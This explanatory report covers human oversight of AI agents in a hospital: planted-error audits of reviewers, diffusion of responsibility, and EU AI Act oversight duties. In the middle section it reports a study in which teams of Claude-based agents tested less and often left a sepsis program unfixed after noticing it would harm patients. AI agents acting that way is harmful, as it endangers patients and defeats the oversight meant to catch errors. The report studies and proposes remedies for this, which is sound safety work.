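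Reassigning the last topic wouldn't help. The engineer and the developer caught 18 of its 50 errors between them, and even allowing for chance, together they would probably catch no more than about half. They may just have been careless, so the hospital could first tell them that each program contains an error and give them plenty of time to find it. If they still can't, the hospital should record in the directory that nobody on the team can judge this topic. It could then hire a specialist, build automated tests that run many updates at once, or stop the agents from making such changes. Until it does one of these, it shouldn't count a review of this topic as a check.

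The results also help estimate how many errors the random sample contained. Over the same three months, the reviewers check 250 randomly chosen changes and find 6 errors. These changes all concern the last two topics, since people already review every change to doses and the laboratory feed. On those two topics the assigned reviewer caught 48 of 100 planted errors, so the sample probably contained about 12 or 13 errors (6/0.48), a rate of 5 percent. With only 6 found, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11 percent. At 5 percent, 13 or 14 of the 270 changes that go into use unreviewed each week would be faulty.

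An audit improves only the accuracy of the directory. The team also has to share the new entries and act on them, or the engineer will keep approving access changes out of habit. After a new model arrives, the hospital could review every change on the affected topics for a few weeks. It could free up the time by reviewing fewer of the changes the agents are least sure of, since the same level of confidence may not indicate the same accuracy in the new model as in the old one.

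### When everyone thinks someone else is checking

Adding a second reviewer can make oversight worse if each relies on the other to catch errors. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70 percent of errors. Two who work just as hard and make independent mistakes would together catch 91 percent. But if each relaxes and catches only 35 percent, together they catch about 58 percent. The pair beats the single reviewer only if each still catches more than about 45 percent.

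"Diffusion of responsibility" is psychologists' term for this loss of personal responsibility in a group. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

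A single agent usually built a safer program than a team made up of a manager and eight coders who were each responsible for one part. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with two others. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients.

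Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This suggests diffusion of responsibility explains most of the difference. However, the AI model that labeled these behaviors had access to each program's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviors explained much less of the difference.

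The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, one coder with authority to change any part of the program, with a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system. Naming a safety lead alone was less reliable, but it worked better than having agents review one another's work or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, neither of which reliably helped.

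The experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital, or whether a safety lead would reduce it as much there, because people differ from these agents. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent may stay within its assigned part when an engineer would ask a colleague. The coders in the basic team also had no way to message each other. But people get tired and worry about interfering with a colleague's work.

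But the gap it exposed could easily arise among people. The pharmacist checks doses, the engineer checks the feed and the agent tests its own code, but nobody follows a blood result from the laboratory to the recommended dose. The hospital could put one person in charge of that test, with enough time to do it and the authority to stop the calculator. This person needn't be able to judge every part, but must know who can and check whether they have done so.

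### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organizations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

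These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the law lists and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. The later date might apply to the dosing calculator if EU law treats it as a medical device. Lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened a more general duty, so organizations must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

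Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak standard. The pharmacist could attend a talk on it and still approve code she can't read. Testing her on planted errors, and again after major updates, would give much better evidence that she understands the system's limits.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, including for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the second person sees the first one's answer before checking, they may sign off without really checking the match themselves.
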